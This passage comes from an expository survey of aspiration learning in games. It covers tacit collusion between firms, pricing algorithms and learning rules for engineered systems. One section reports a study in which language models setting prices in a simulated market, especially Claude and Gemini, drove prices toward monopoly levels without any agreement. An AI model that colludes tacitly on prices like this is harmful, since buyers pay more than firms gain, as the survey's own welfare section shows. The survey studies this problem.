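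The temptation payoff must not be too high either. Masuda and Nakamura report a proof by Posch and colleagues that players whose aspirations adjust very slowly and who always switch when dissatisfied cooperate only under this condition. In the running game, a player who defects by mistake during mutual cooperation gets 4 and then 1. This leaves its aspiration slightly below 3, so it is satisfied when cooperation resumes. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, its aspiration would end up slightly above 3, and mutual cooperation would disappoint it. When adjustment is very slow, the dividing line is a temptation payoff of 5, where mutual cooperation pays the average of the temptation and mutual-defection payoffs. The same comparison determines whether Pavlov players can resist constant defectors.

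### Whether learning itself can evolve

Tanabe and Masuda also let the initial aspiration and the speed h evolve. In each generation of their simulation, each of 500 players played 200 rounds against every other player, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. At first, all players had fixed aspirations below 0 and began every game by defecting.

Cooperation evolved in three stages. First h rose, because learners could turn occasional mistakes into cooperation with each other. The average initial aspiration then climbed slowly past 2, the mutual-defection payoff, because players with higher aspirations started cooperating sooner. Finally, h fell somewhat around the time the aspiration passed 2. In five runs with the main settings, the first stage took about 26,000 generations on average, and the initial aspiration passed 2 after about 376,000. When Tanabe and Masuda made learning costly, h declined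 further once cooperation was established. They interpret this as the Baldwin effect, in which learning speeds up the evolution of a behavior that later becomes innate.

Without learning, the initial aspiration gets stuck near 2. A few Pavlov players cannot invade a population that is satisfied with mutual defection if three times the mutual-defection payoff exceeds the mutual-cooperation payoff plus twice the payoff for cooperating with a defector. With the paper's payoffs, the first quantity is 6 and the second is 4, so the condition holds. In the running example, both equal 3, so the case is borderline and it is less clear that learning is necessary.

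Players must make some mistakes, but not too many. Without mistakes, players who start at mutual defection never leave it. With a 10% error rate, players satisfied with mutual defection could invade a population of Pavlov players.

All these players face the same payoffs. In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang study unequal players. They note that reciprocity promotes cooperation when players are similar enough to have about the same influence on each other, and that most work on inequality assumes players know one another's strategies. These strategies are hard to infer even from the complete history of play. In Chen and colleagues' model, players instead use only their own information to look for strategies that satisfy their aspirations.

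Inequality can still make cooperation harder for such a learner. Suppose one player in the running game gets only 1.5 from mutual cooperation, while the other still gets 3. The first player's learning rule doesn't use the other's payoff, but its aspiration must now be between 1 and 1.5, rather than between 1 and 3, for it to reject mutual defection and accept mutual cooperation.

### How long the long run is

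Karandikar and colleagues' theorem concerns the long run, which may be too long to matter in practice. How long the players take to cooperate depends mainly on where they start. Two players who aspire to a payoff of 2 can reach mutual cooperation without any shock to their aspirations, but two who are satisfied with mutual defection have to wait for an upward shock. With η = 0.001, that wait averages about 1,000 rounds, and a small shock may have no effect.

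The conditions that make cooperation more complete also lengthen this wait. With λ = 0.999, η must be about 0.0001 to keep disruptions to 5% of rounds, and the first upward shock then comes after about 10,000 rounds. Napel suggests that his model could describe flatmates who repeatedly decide what film to watch. If they decided every evening, 1,000 rounds would take almost three years and 10,000 rounds would take more than 27.

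Simulations suggest that players can do well far from these limits. Napel's bargainers rarely disagreed even though their aspirations moved quickly and shocks were common. Masuda and Nakamura's learners often cooperated within 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this speed depends on strong reactions to disappointment and a suitable initial aspiration, neither of which the theorem requires.

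Napel also questions whether shocks would be rare in practice. His simulations give some support for slow adjustment, since players with persistent aspirations earn more and evolution might favor them. But players with frequent shocks also earn more, and he leaves open how relevant the limit of very rare shocks is.

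## Firms that learn by aspiration and the rise of collusion

In Palomino and Vega-Redondo's large population, the share of people who cooperate stays below one half because people keep meeting new partners. Firms often face the same rival for years, while investors compare their profits with those of companies in other markets. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, shows that these two conditions together can lead nearly every firm to cooperate with its rival. For firms, cooperation means keeping output low and prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion if prices stay above the competitive level without an agreement.

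### Two firms and one price

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and have no costs. This table shows some possible outcomes:

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (Nash equilibrium) | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and 3 (largest joint profit) | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (best deviation from 3) | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |
| 6 and 6 (price equals cost) | 0 | 0 and 0 |

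The "competitive level" below means the price at the Nash equilibrium, which is 4 here, although fiercer competition could push the price down to zero. If the firms can produce only 3 or 4 units, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm gets 18 if both produce 3 and 16 if both produce 4. If one produces 3 and the other produces 4, the first gets 15 and the second gets 20.

### Keeping up with the average

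Dixon's economy consists of a very large number of these duopolies, and each firm always faces the same rival. In every round, a firm does the following:

1. It compares its profit with the average profit of all firms in the economy.
2. If its profit is at least the average, it keeps its output.
3. If its profit is lower, it experiments. Every possible output has at least some minimum chance of being its next choice.

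Dixon justifies the aspiration by pointing to pressure from the capital market. A firm that earns less than the normal profit for too long may go bankrupt, lose its managers or attract a takeover. The model works the same way if a new firm replaces the failed one. A firm does not need to know what its rival is doing or that it has a rival at all.

Suppose firms can produce only 3 or 4 units, and firms that experiment choose between the two by coin toss. At the start, both firms produce 3 in a quarter of the markets, both produce 4 in another quarter, and one produces 3 and the other 4 in the rest. The average profit is 17.25. Firms in the 4-and-4 markets earn less than that, as does the firm producing 3 in each mixed market, so these firms are dissatisfied.

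| Rounds played | Markets where both produce 3 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17.25 |
| 1 | 31% | 17.19 |
| 2 | 39% | 17.30 |
| 10 | 76% | 17.72 |
| 20 | 92% | 17.91 |

Average profit falls slightly at first because many firms that earned 15 switch to producing 4. But the share of collusive markets never falls. When both firms in a market produce 3, each earns 18. The economy's average cannot exceed 18, so these firms never experiment.

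Dixon's proof for any finite list of outputs builds on this. When two firms with equal outputs earn less than the average, both experiment, and there is some minimum chance that both choose the collusive output, 3. If such markets remained common, the collusive share would eventually exceed 100%, so their share must fall to zero. The share of markets with unequal outputs and a dissatisfied firm must also fall to zero, because these markets keep turning into markets with equal outputs. In the long run, every firm earns at least the average, which is possible only if all earn the same, and because some already earn 18, all must earn 18.

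A firm that deviated to an output of 4.5 would earn 20.25 and be satisfied, but its rival would not be. The rival could earn at most about 14.1, by producing 3.75, so it would keep experimenting. Once it tried an output above 3.5, the deviating firm would earn less than 18. If the average were close to 18, both firms would then experiment until they returned to 3. The rival's search works as an unintended punishment, as in Bendor and colleagues' model. Dixon's theorem allows satisfied firms to experiment occasionally, but only if they do so less and less over time.

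Dixon also simulated the duopoly with 21 possible outputs, ranging from 1.2 to 7.2 in the units used here. The average profit approached 18 but dropped suddenly several times, because each time it passed the profit in a large group of markets, all the firms in that group became dissatisfied and began experimenting at once. Early on, more markets were at the Nash equilibrium than at the collusive outcome, since a profit of 16 was still above average. Progress toward collusion was slow because two experimenting firms had only a 1 in 441 chance of both choosing 3.

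### What the theorem needs

The result depends on several assumptions, and Dixon shows what happens when some of them fail:

- **An equal split must give the largest total profit.** Dixon considers a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator. The total is largest when only one player defects. Play then never settles, and both players cooperate in only 12.5% of the markets at any time.
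- **Aspirations must not stay too high.** If every firm aspired to the 20.25 that some deviating firm once earned, two firms producing 3 would be dissatisfied.
- **Experiments must be varied.** If a dissatisfied firm always chose its best reply, a firm producing 3 against 4 would switch to 4 and stay there. Any small chance of choosing other outputs restores the result.
- **Some firms must start colluding.** If all firms produce 4, each earns exactly the average of 16 and none experiments.
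- **The firms must be alike.** If one firm in each market had an extra cost of 1, collusion would yield 18 and 17. The second firm would be below the average of 17.5 and would never settle. Dixon's remedy is to let inefficient firms aspire to less. The economy can then also settle at competition if average profits start low enough.

Dixon's result also requires firms to compare their profits with those in other markets. He contrasts it with Vega-Redondo's (1997) model, in which firms imitate competitors in a single market. If two firms produce 4 and 5 units, the price is 3 and they earn 12 and 15. The larger producer earns more whenever the price is above zero, so firms that copy the more successful one keep expanding until the price equals their cost. The outcome depends on whose payoff the players use as their standard, as it did in Posch's model.

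### A test with students

Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006), in *Learning to collude*, tested the theory on undergraduates at the University of York. They ran ten sessions with nine or ten participants each, and one session used students who had already taken part. In the other nine sessions, the price was 24 minus total output, so profits were four times those in the duopoly used as the running example.

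For each "day" of trading, participants chose one of six production rules, which included always producing the Nash output, giving the best reply to the rival's output and copying the rival's output. Each participant's rule was then matched against everyone else's. At the end of the day, participants saw their own profit and the average profit, but not the payoff table. Most sessions lasted about 80 days. In half of the sessions, participants could also pay to see another participant's rule and profit.

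In the units of the running duopoly, average profits over the last ten days ranged from 15.7 to 17.8. Seven sessions ended closer to the collusive profit of 18 than to the Nash profit of 16, two ended between 16 and 17, and one ended below 16. Dixon and colleagues also found that aspiration rules described individual choices better than simple reinforcement did, particularly in the sessions that became collusive.

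The experiment supports the theory less strongly than it seems to, because its design made collusion easier. Two participants who copied each other shared the largest joint profit, and neither could gain by choosing another of the six rules. Collusion was therefore a Nash equilibrium of the experiment, but it isn't one when firms choose outputs directly. The experiment also had everyone play against everyone else, whereas Dixon's theorem requires fixed pairs.

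### Collusion by trial and error

A firm may have only its past profits to compare its current profit with. In *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998), each firm changes its output by one small step per round. If its profit rose after the last change, it takes another step in the same direction, and if its profit fell, it reverses direction. The previous profit thus serves as an aspiration that the firm updates every round.

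Suppose both firms produce 4 units and both happen to cut their output to 3.9. The price rises to 4.2 and each earns 16.38 instead of 16, so both continue to cut. Once each produces less than 3 units, further cuts reduce profit, so both raise output again. Their output then moves back and forth around the level that maximizes joint profit. If either firm had made the first cut alone, it would have earned only 15.99, but neither can tell how much of its gain came from its rival's cut.

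This works for firms with unequal outputs because the smaller firm is the first to find further cuts unprofitable. It then expands while the larger firm is still shrinking, so their outputs move closer together. Huck and colleagues prove that two firms with the same costs converge to the joint maximum, provided each occasionally reverses direction by mistake. Simulations with two to ten firms always reached it too. Without the mistakes, ten firms got stuck elsewhere in about 20% of runs.

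A firm whose steps are twice as large as its rivals' ends up producing twice as much as each of them, although total output stays at the monopoly level. If firms instead set the size of each step by the ratio of the last profit change to the last output change, the simulated process converges to the Nash equilibrium.

Huck and colleagues compared the rule with an experiment they had run earlier. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 80% of the subjects' changes, but total output was far from the collusive level. Subjects usually moved by more than one step, and some occasionally broke the rule. A rule can therefore predict most individual decisions correctly and still get the market outcome wrong.

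It may also take people a long time to reach collusion. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues showed subjects in groups of two or three everyone's outputs and profits, but not how profits depended on output. Within 50 rounds the price was close to cost, as Vega-Redondo's theory of imitation predicts. After about 100 rounds, outputs began to fall, and they kept falling past the Nash level without levelling off there. The experiment ran for 1,200 rounds, and a study of ordinary length would have shown only the competitive phase.

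More firms make collusion harder. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth conclude that "four remain many" even with 1,200 rounds. In the running duopoly example, the best deviation from the joint maximum raises a firm's profit by 12.5%, from 18 to 20.25. With four firms in the same market, each would produce 1.5 and earn 9 at the joint maximum, and the best deviation would earn about 14.1, or 56% more. The trial-and-error simulations, in which even ten firms colluded, do not capture this difficulty because the simulated firms move only one small step at a time.

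### Pricing algorithms without an aspiration

Concern about tacit collusion has grown since companies began letting software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price. After each round, the method moves its estimate for the price just used toward the profit received plus the discounted value of the best price. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

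Q-learning and the bandit algorithm UCB1 have no aspiration because they compare prices with each other, not with a standard. However, *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) states in a footnote that the sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) minimize regret and that this is identical to aspiration learning.

Hansen and colleagues' sellers use upper confidence bounds, and they behave differently from aspiration learners. Suppose a seller always earns 18 from one option and 16 from another. An aspiration learner with a standard of 17 stays with the better option once it has found it, while one with a standard of 19 keeps switching. Hansen and colleagues' sellers would choose the better option almost all the time but keep returning to the other at longer and longer intervals. They also never calculate their regret.

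The closest aspiration rule is probably Gilboa and Schmeidler's, but even a learner using it can keep choosing a poor option if nothing raises its aspiration.

Aspiration learning and regret minimization can lead to the same outcome. Cho and Matsui show that aspiration learning leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) make the more cautious claim that machine-learning algorithms have characteristics similar to those of the aspiration learners studied by Karandikar, Bendor and their colleagues.

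### When bandit algorithms collude

The running duopoly example shows how Hansen and colleagues' sellers come to collude. Each firm uses UCB1 to choose between producing 3 and 4 units, and profits have no random variation. Each firm tries both outputs once in the first two rounds. If they try them in the same order, both record a profit of 18 for producing 3 units and 16 for producing 4. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 15 for 3 units and 20 for 4. Either way, their records are identical, so they make the same choice in every later round.

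From then on, an output of 4 always yields 16 and an output of 3 always yields 18. Even if 4 looked better at first, its average falls toward 16 while the average for 3 rises toward 18, so each firm concludes that 3 is the better output. Neither firm finds out that it could earn 20 by producing 4 while its rival produces 3, because the two always switch together. Hansen and colleagues prove this result for two prices, showing that the share of rounds with the low price tends to zero.

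Random variation in profits can keep sellers' prices from moving together and approaching the monopoly level. Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers with 91 possible prices, a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when profits were very noisy and 0.75 when there was little noise. The sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest simulations and in 69% of the least noisy ones. When the sellers instead chose the price with the highest average profit 99% of the time and a random price 1% of the time, prices stayed at about 0.41 at every noise level.

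Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend these results to many bandit algorithms that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

- Two copies of a deterministic algorithm always end up colluding.
- If both algorithms choose partly at random but explore less and less over time, they sometimes collude.
- If both keep choosing at random at a constant rate, they never collude in the long run.

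The algorithms that never collude also earn less for a seller without competitors, because they keep choosing prices at random after finding the best one. A company that picks its software for good performance in an ordinary bandit problem may therefore end up with an algorithm that can collude.

Banchio and Mantegazza found that some Q-learners cooperate much of the time even though they keep experimenting at random. In the running duopoly, suppose two of these learners produce 3 and one discovers that producing 4 earns it 20. Its rival's profit falls to 15, so the rival soon produces 4 too. Both then earn 16, and their estimates of what 4 earns fall. They rarely try 3, so their estimates for 3 stay near the 18 they earned before. Both go back to 3 as a result, and the cycle repeats.

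This differs from Douglas and colleagues' result for constant random choice, probably because the learners use past profits differently. Douglas and colleagues' bandit algorithms average all past profits, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's learners give recent profits a fixed weight, so their estimates can keep swinging. The cycle also depends on outdated estimates for the action a learner rarely takes. A learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that the operator of an online auction could prevent collusion by giving bidders enough information to update their estimates this way.

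### Pricing models that leave out the rival

Many companies use a simpler method than Q-learning. They estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that maximizes profit on that curve. The estimate is misspecified if it ignores competitors' prices.

Suppose a seller's sales are

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price,

and the rival has the same kind of demand. With no costs, the Nash price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6, as in the running duopoly. If the rival always charges 4, the seller finds that its sales are 16 − 2 × own price and correctly charges 4. But if the two prices have always moved together, its data show sales of 12 − own price. It underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, so it charges 6.

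Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that firms' prices can start to move together without any initial coordination. Firms first try random prices independently, then repeatedly re-estimate demand and adjust their prices. If their average trial prices were similar and all on the same side of the Nash price, they end up charging more than the Nash price. Such trial prices lead the firms to raise or lower their prices together, and this correlation misleads them.

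The starting price strongly affects how high prices go. In the example, with a long horizon and very small experiments, two firms that experimented around a price of 3 would end up close to the monopoly price of 6, while two that experimented around 5 would stay near 5. Baek and colleagues also simulated rental companies using estimates from the Boston apartment market, with different products and a more realistic demand curve, and prices again rose above the competitive level.

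Independent experiments have the opposite effect if they never stop. Baek and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which firms keep varying their prices independently and converge to the Nash equilibrium. Their prices stay above it only if the firms correlate their experiments or imitate each other's prices.

In Cho and Williams's model, the Nash equilibrium is stable, but prices repeatedly escape from it. Each firm gives some weight to the possibility that its rival's price follows its own. Occasionally, random shocks push both prices up together, and each firm becomes more confident that its rival is following it. Both firms then raise their prices further, which seems to confirm the belief, until prices reach the monopoly level. The correlation then fades, and independent shocks bring prices back down. The firms care only about current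 profit, so they have no reason to punish each other.

### Markets of language models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices in a simulated market with four firms. The models were the cheapest from each of four providers: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Lee instructed each model to maximize long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies. Each round, each model received all four firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each.

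His collusion index is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Firms in the market | Average index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
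| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The index for GPT is negative because these firms' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers, not because the firms competed. Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The market with one of each model had a much lower index than the average single-model market, but neither this difference nor any other mixture's remains statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons.

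In mixed markets, the firms that pushed prices up did not gain the most from it. Gemini started at the highest price, but DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them.

Another result suggests that this tolerance is not the behavior of a satisfied aspiration learner. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the Nash profit. If they had aspired to the Nash profit, they would have tried another price. In their written notes, the models described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

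### What buyers lose

An aspiration that leads two firms to their best joint outcome makes their customers worse off. When the firms in the duopoly example cut output from 4 units each to 3, their combined profit rises from 32 to 36. The price rises from 4 to 6, and the buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18. Buyers lose 14, which is more than the 4 the firms gain. The collusive outcome is Pareto-efficient only if buyers are left out.

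Competition law does not easily cover this kind of collusion because courts often look for evidence of an agreement. Cho and Williams cite the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude only if their strategies reward high prices and punish deviations. Neither Dixon's firms nor Hansen and colleagues' sellers have such strategies. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a 2024 US bill, targeted algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Hansen and colleagues' sellers would comply with it because they use only their own prices and profits.

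## Aspiration rules designed to reach efficient outcomes

Hansen and colleagues' sellers reach their best joint outcome although nobody designed them to. Engineers sometimes want such an outcome. The turbines in a wind farm, for example, affect one another's output, and the operator wants the largest total. A designer can give every turbine the same learning rule, but each turbine may be able to measure only its own payoff. Several rules for such players use aspirations, some leading to an equilibrium and others to the largest total.

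### Moods and benchmarks

Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives each player a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff that serves as its aspiration, and one of four labels called moods. The mood determines what the player does next:

- A content player repeats its benchmark action, but with a small probability ε it tries another. It adopts the new action only if the payoff exceeds the benchmark.
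- If a content player's payoff changes without an experiment of its own, somebody else must have changed action. The player becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall, and plays its benchmark action once more. If the payoff is still higher, the player raises its benchmark and is content again. If it is still lower, the player becomes discontent.
- A discontent player picks an action at random every round. Each time it has some chance of becoming content, and its latest action and payoff are then its new benchmarks.

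The table shows one possible course of play in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Both players start content with mutual cooperation, and player 1 experiments in round 1.

| Round | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Moods afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | content, watchful |
| 2 | defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | content, discontent |
| 3 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | watchful, discontent |
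| 4 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | discontent, discontent |
| 5 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | content, content |

Once both players are content with mutual defection, a single experiment has no lasting effect. The player who tries cooperation gets 0 and goes back to defecting. The other gets 4 and becomes hopeful, but its payoff returns to 1 in the next round, so it keeps its old benchmark. Only two experiments at the same time or in close succession can end mutual defection. With ε = 0.01, this happens about once in 3,300 rounds. Mutual cooperation lasts only about 50 rounds on average, because a single experiment is enough to end it.

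Young proves that the same difference exists in general. If a game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes, then for small enough ε the players are at such an equilibrium in as large a share of rounds as desired. With three or more players, the game must also be interdependent, meaning any group of players can change the payoff of someone outside it. Otherwise, a player whose payoff never changes could stay content with an action that prevents the others from reaching equilibrium.

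This theorem concerns equilibrium, not efficiency. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, it implies mutual defection, and in the Stag Hunt it does not determine which of the two equilibria the players reach.

### Settling more readily at high payoffs

In Young's rule, the chance that a discontent player becomes content may depend on its payoff, but it stays within fixed limits as ε shrinks. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) makes this chance depend on ε as well, so that players become much less likely to accept low payoffs than high ones as experiments become rarer. If the game is interdependent and has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, the players then spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. This is mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt but still mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

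The difference in acceptance can be small in practice. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) applies a rule of this kind to radio transmitters. With K players and payoffs scaled so that the highest is 1, a discontent player accepts payoff u with probability ε^F(u), where

F(u) = 0.2 × (1 − u)/K.

Suppose two discontent players in the Stag Hunt happen to choose the same action, and ε = 0.01. Both accept the payoff of 4 from mutual cooperation with certainty, and both accept the payoff of 1 from mutual defection with a probability of 50%. For mutual cooperation to be 100 times as likely to be accepted as mutual defection, ε would have to be about 1 in 20 trillion.

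Marden, Young and Pao (2014), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality through Distributed Learning*, drop the hopeful and watchful moods. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) explains that these two moods are what allows a rule to identify Nash equilibria. Without them, the players can settle on an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each round goes as follows:

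1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that it experiments with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of players. A discontent player chooses at random.
2. A content player whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks stays content.
3. Any other player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff) and takes its latest action and payoff as benchmarks. Otherwise it is discontent.

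The running Prisoner's Dilemma, with its payoffs divided by 4, illustrates why this favors the largest total. If two discontent players happen to cooperate, each gets 0.75 and accepts it with probability ε^0.25, so both accept with probability ε^0.5. In general, both accept with probability ε^(2 − total payoff). With ε = 0.01, this is 10% for mutual cooperation, 1% when only one player defects and 0.1% for mutual defection. Every outcome is equally easy to disturb, since one experiment is enough, so the players spend most of their time at the outcome they are most likely to accept.

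A player who defects on a cooperator is content with the 4 it gets, but the cooperator becomes discontent and begins to search. This search soon lowers the defector's payoff, and then the defector searches too.

Marden and colleagues prove that, when ε is small enough, players in interdependent games spend nearly all their time at an outcome with the largest total payoff. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends this kind of result to games with random disturbances drawn from a finite set.

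The rule can leave players at a bad outcome for a very long time. With c = 2 and ε = 0.01, it leads to mutual cooperation in about 76% of rounds in the running game, but players who have settled on a bad outcome stay there for 5,000 rounds on average before someone experiments. With ε = 0.0001, cooperation rises to about 98%, but the average wait grows to 50 million rounds. The wait also grows with more players, because c must be at least the number of players. With ten players, each would experiment with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰ per round even at ε = 0.01.

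Some later designs give players a little more information. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), Menon and Baras let players tell their neighbors whether they are content, without revealing any payoffs. The game then no longer has to be interdependent, as long as payoffs and messages together connect all the players. Two more recent schemes that use such signals have explicit guarantees for a finite number of rounds.

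### Starting high and coming down

Under the mood-based rules, players leave a bad outcome only by experimenting. A learner can instead avoid settling on one by starting with an aspiration that is too high and lowering it slowly, as in Stimpson and Goodrich's *Learning to Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (2003). Their players repeat an action if its payoff meets their aspiration and otherwise choose at random, while the aspiration moves toward the payoffs they receive. Unlike Karandikar and colleagues' players, they need no shocks to their aspirations.

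Suppose both players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma start with an aspiration of 4, and each update gives the old aspiration a weight of 0.99. At first, a player is satisfied only by defecting while the other cooperates, so at least one player is always dissatisfied. They keep searching and earn an average payoff of about 1.75, so their aspirations fall below 3 after roughly 60 rounds. Mutual cooperation now satisfies both players, while mutual defection still falls far short of their aspirations. They typically find mutual cooperation within about ten more rounds and stay there.

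The aspirations fall past the payoff from mutual cooperation before they reach the lower payoff from mutual defection. As in Karandikar and colleagues' model, they must adjust slowly, because otherwise a few payoffs of 0 could lower them enough to make mutual defection satisfactory too.

Slow adjustment lowers the learner's payoff against an opponent who always defects. With a weight of 0.99, the learner chooses at random for about 190 rounds, averaging 0.5 per round when it could have earned 1 by defecting. Its aspiration then falls below 1, and it settles on defection.

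High initial aspirations and payoff-dependent acceptance both make players reject mediocre outcomes while better ones may be available. However, as with Gilboa and Schmeidler's single learner, high initial aspirations prompt only one search, while rare experiments let players search again but interrupt good outcomes.

S++, an algorithm by Jacob Crandall, uses a falling aspiration to choose among whole strategies instead of single actions. It computes these strategies from the payoff table, so it needs more information than the other rules in this section. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) tested S++ with people in repeated games and found that it did not reliably establish cooperation with them without communication. S#, a version that also exchanged short messages, cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other.

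### Payoffs measured with noise

Even tiny measurement errors can disrupt a rule that compares each payoff with a benchmark. Suppose two of Young's players are content with mutual cooperation, and each payoff of 3 comes with a small random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Half of the measurements are then below 3, and two low ones in a row make a player discontent, so the players start searching although nothing in the game has changed. The first such pair takes about six rounds on average, or fewer, since high measurements also raise the benchmark.

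As a partial remedy, Young's own extension lets a player ignore changes in its payoff up to a fixed tolerance, which could also absorb small errors. The players are then only guaranteed to come close to an equilibrium, and only if every group can change an outsider's payoff by more than the tolerance.

Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, says the problem arises because aspiration rules act directly on the latest measurement. In the one exception he identifies, all players hold their actions fixed during long, synchronized phases so that errors average out. This requires players to coordinate their phases and makes them slow to react when the game changes.

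Reinforcement rules are less sensitive to errors because each payoff changes the choice probabilities only slightly. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, therefore adds an aspiration to a reinforcement rule. All payoffs must be positive, and each player does the following in every round:

1. Choose an action according to the current probabilities or, with a small probability λ, choose one completely at random.
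2. Calculate the reinforcement. If the payoff reaches the aspiration, the reinforcement equals the payoff. If not, subtract a multiple ζ of the shortfall from the payoff, but never go below a small positive number h.
3. Raise the probability q of the chosen action by ε × reinforcement × (1 − q), where ε is now the step size.
4. Move the aspiration toward the payoff, in much smaller steps.

Here, a disappointing payoff still makes an action more likely, though only very slightly, whereas under the Bush–Mosteller rule it makes the action less likely. Errors can change the size of a step but not its direction.

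Chasparis's main example is a Stag Hunt that pays each player 5 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the player who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both players do better when both choose A, but B is safer because it averages 3.5 against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, compared with 3 for A.

Without aspirations, the players end up at mutual B. A player who trembles from mutual A to B still gets 3, which reinforces B quickly, whereas a player who trembles from mutual B to A gets only 1. With aspirations, both trembles lead to a disappointing payoff. At the settings Chasparis simulated, ζ = 30 and h = 0.04, the reinforcement is 0.04 in either case, so trembles don't make either outcome easier to leave. The result then depends on which outcome is easier to reach after a mismatch. A player who restores the match by switching to A gets 5,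 while one who switches to B gets 4. The higher payoff reinforces the switch to A faster, which favors mutual A.

Chasparis proves that the players spend nearly all their time at mutual A in games of this kind, in the limit of very rare trembles, small steps and small h. A more general theorem covers weakly acyclic games, where players can reach an equilibrium from any outcome by changing actions one at a time, with each change benefiting the player who makes it. If leaving an equilibrium always makes the deviating player worse off, play concentrates on equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is again mutual defection.

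When there are several equilibria, the theorem favors those that are easiest to reach through such changes. High payoffs along the way make an equilibrium easier to reach, but so does a short path, so the players can end up at an inefficient equilibrium. Chasparis acknowledges this but expects good outcomes when the players' interests are closely aligned.

In simulations of the Stag Hunt, with and without noise, the share of rounds in which players with aspirations chose mutual A approached 100% as the runs got longer. Without aspirations, the share stayed small. There were only ten runs for each length. The players probably did not reach mutual A in the way the proof describes, because at these settings a lone tremble away from mutual B has practically no chance of lasting, according to the formula. However, two simultaneous trembles to A happen about once in 2,500 rounds and raise each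 player's probability of choosing A from nearly 0 to about 0.3. Two simultaneous trembles from mutual A to B have almost no effect, because players who aspire to 5 are dissatisfied with a payoff of 4.

Smaller steps reduce unwanted switching but lengthen the wait, which Chasparis says may be too long for engineering applications. He suggests starting with large steps and using smaller ones later.

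The guarantee also covers only small errors. Chasparis (2025) simulated errors of at most 0.02 on payoffs between 1 and 5 in an earlier version of the work, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*. The 0.8 arm of the running bandit has far more noise, because it gives a payoff of either 0 or 1, which always differs from its mean by at least 0.2.
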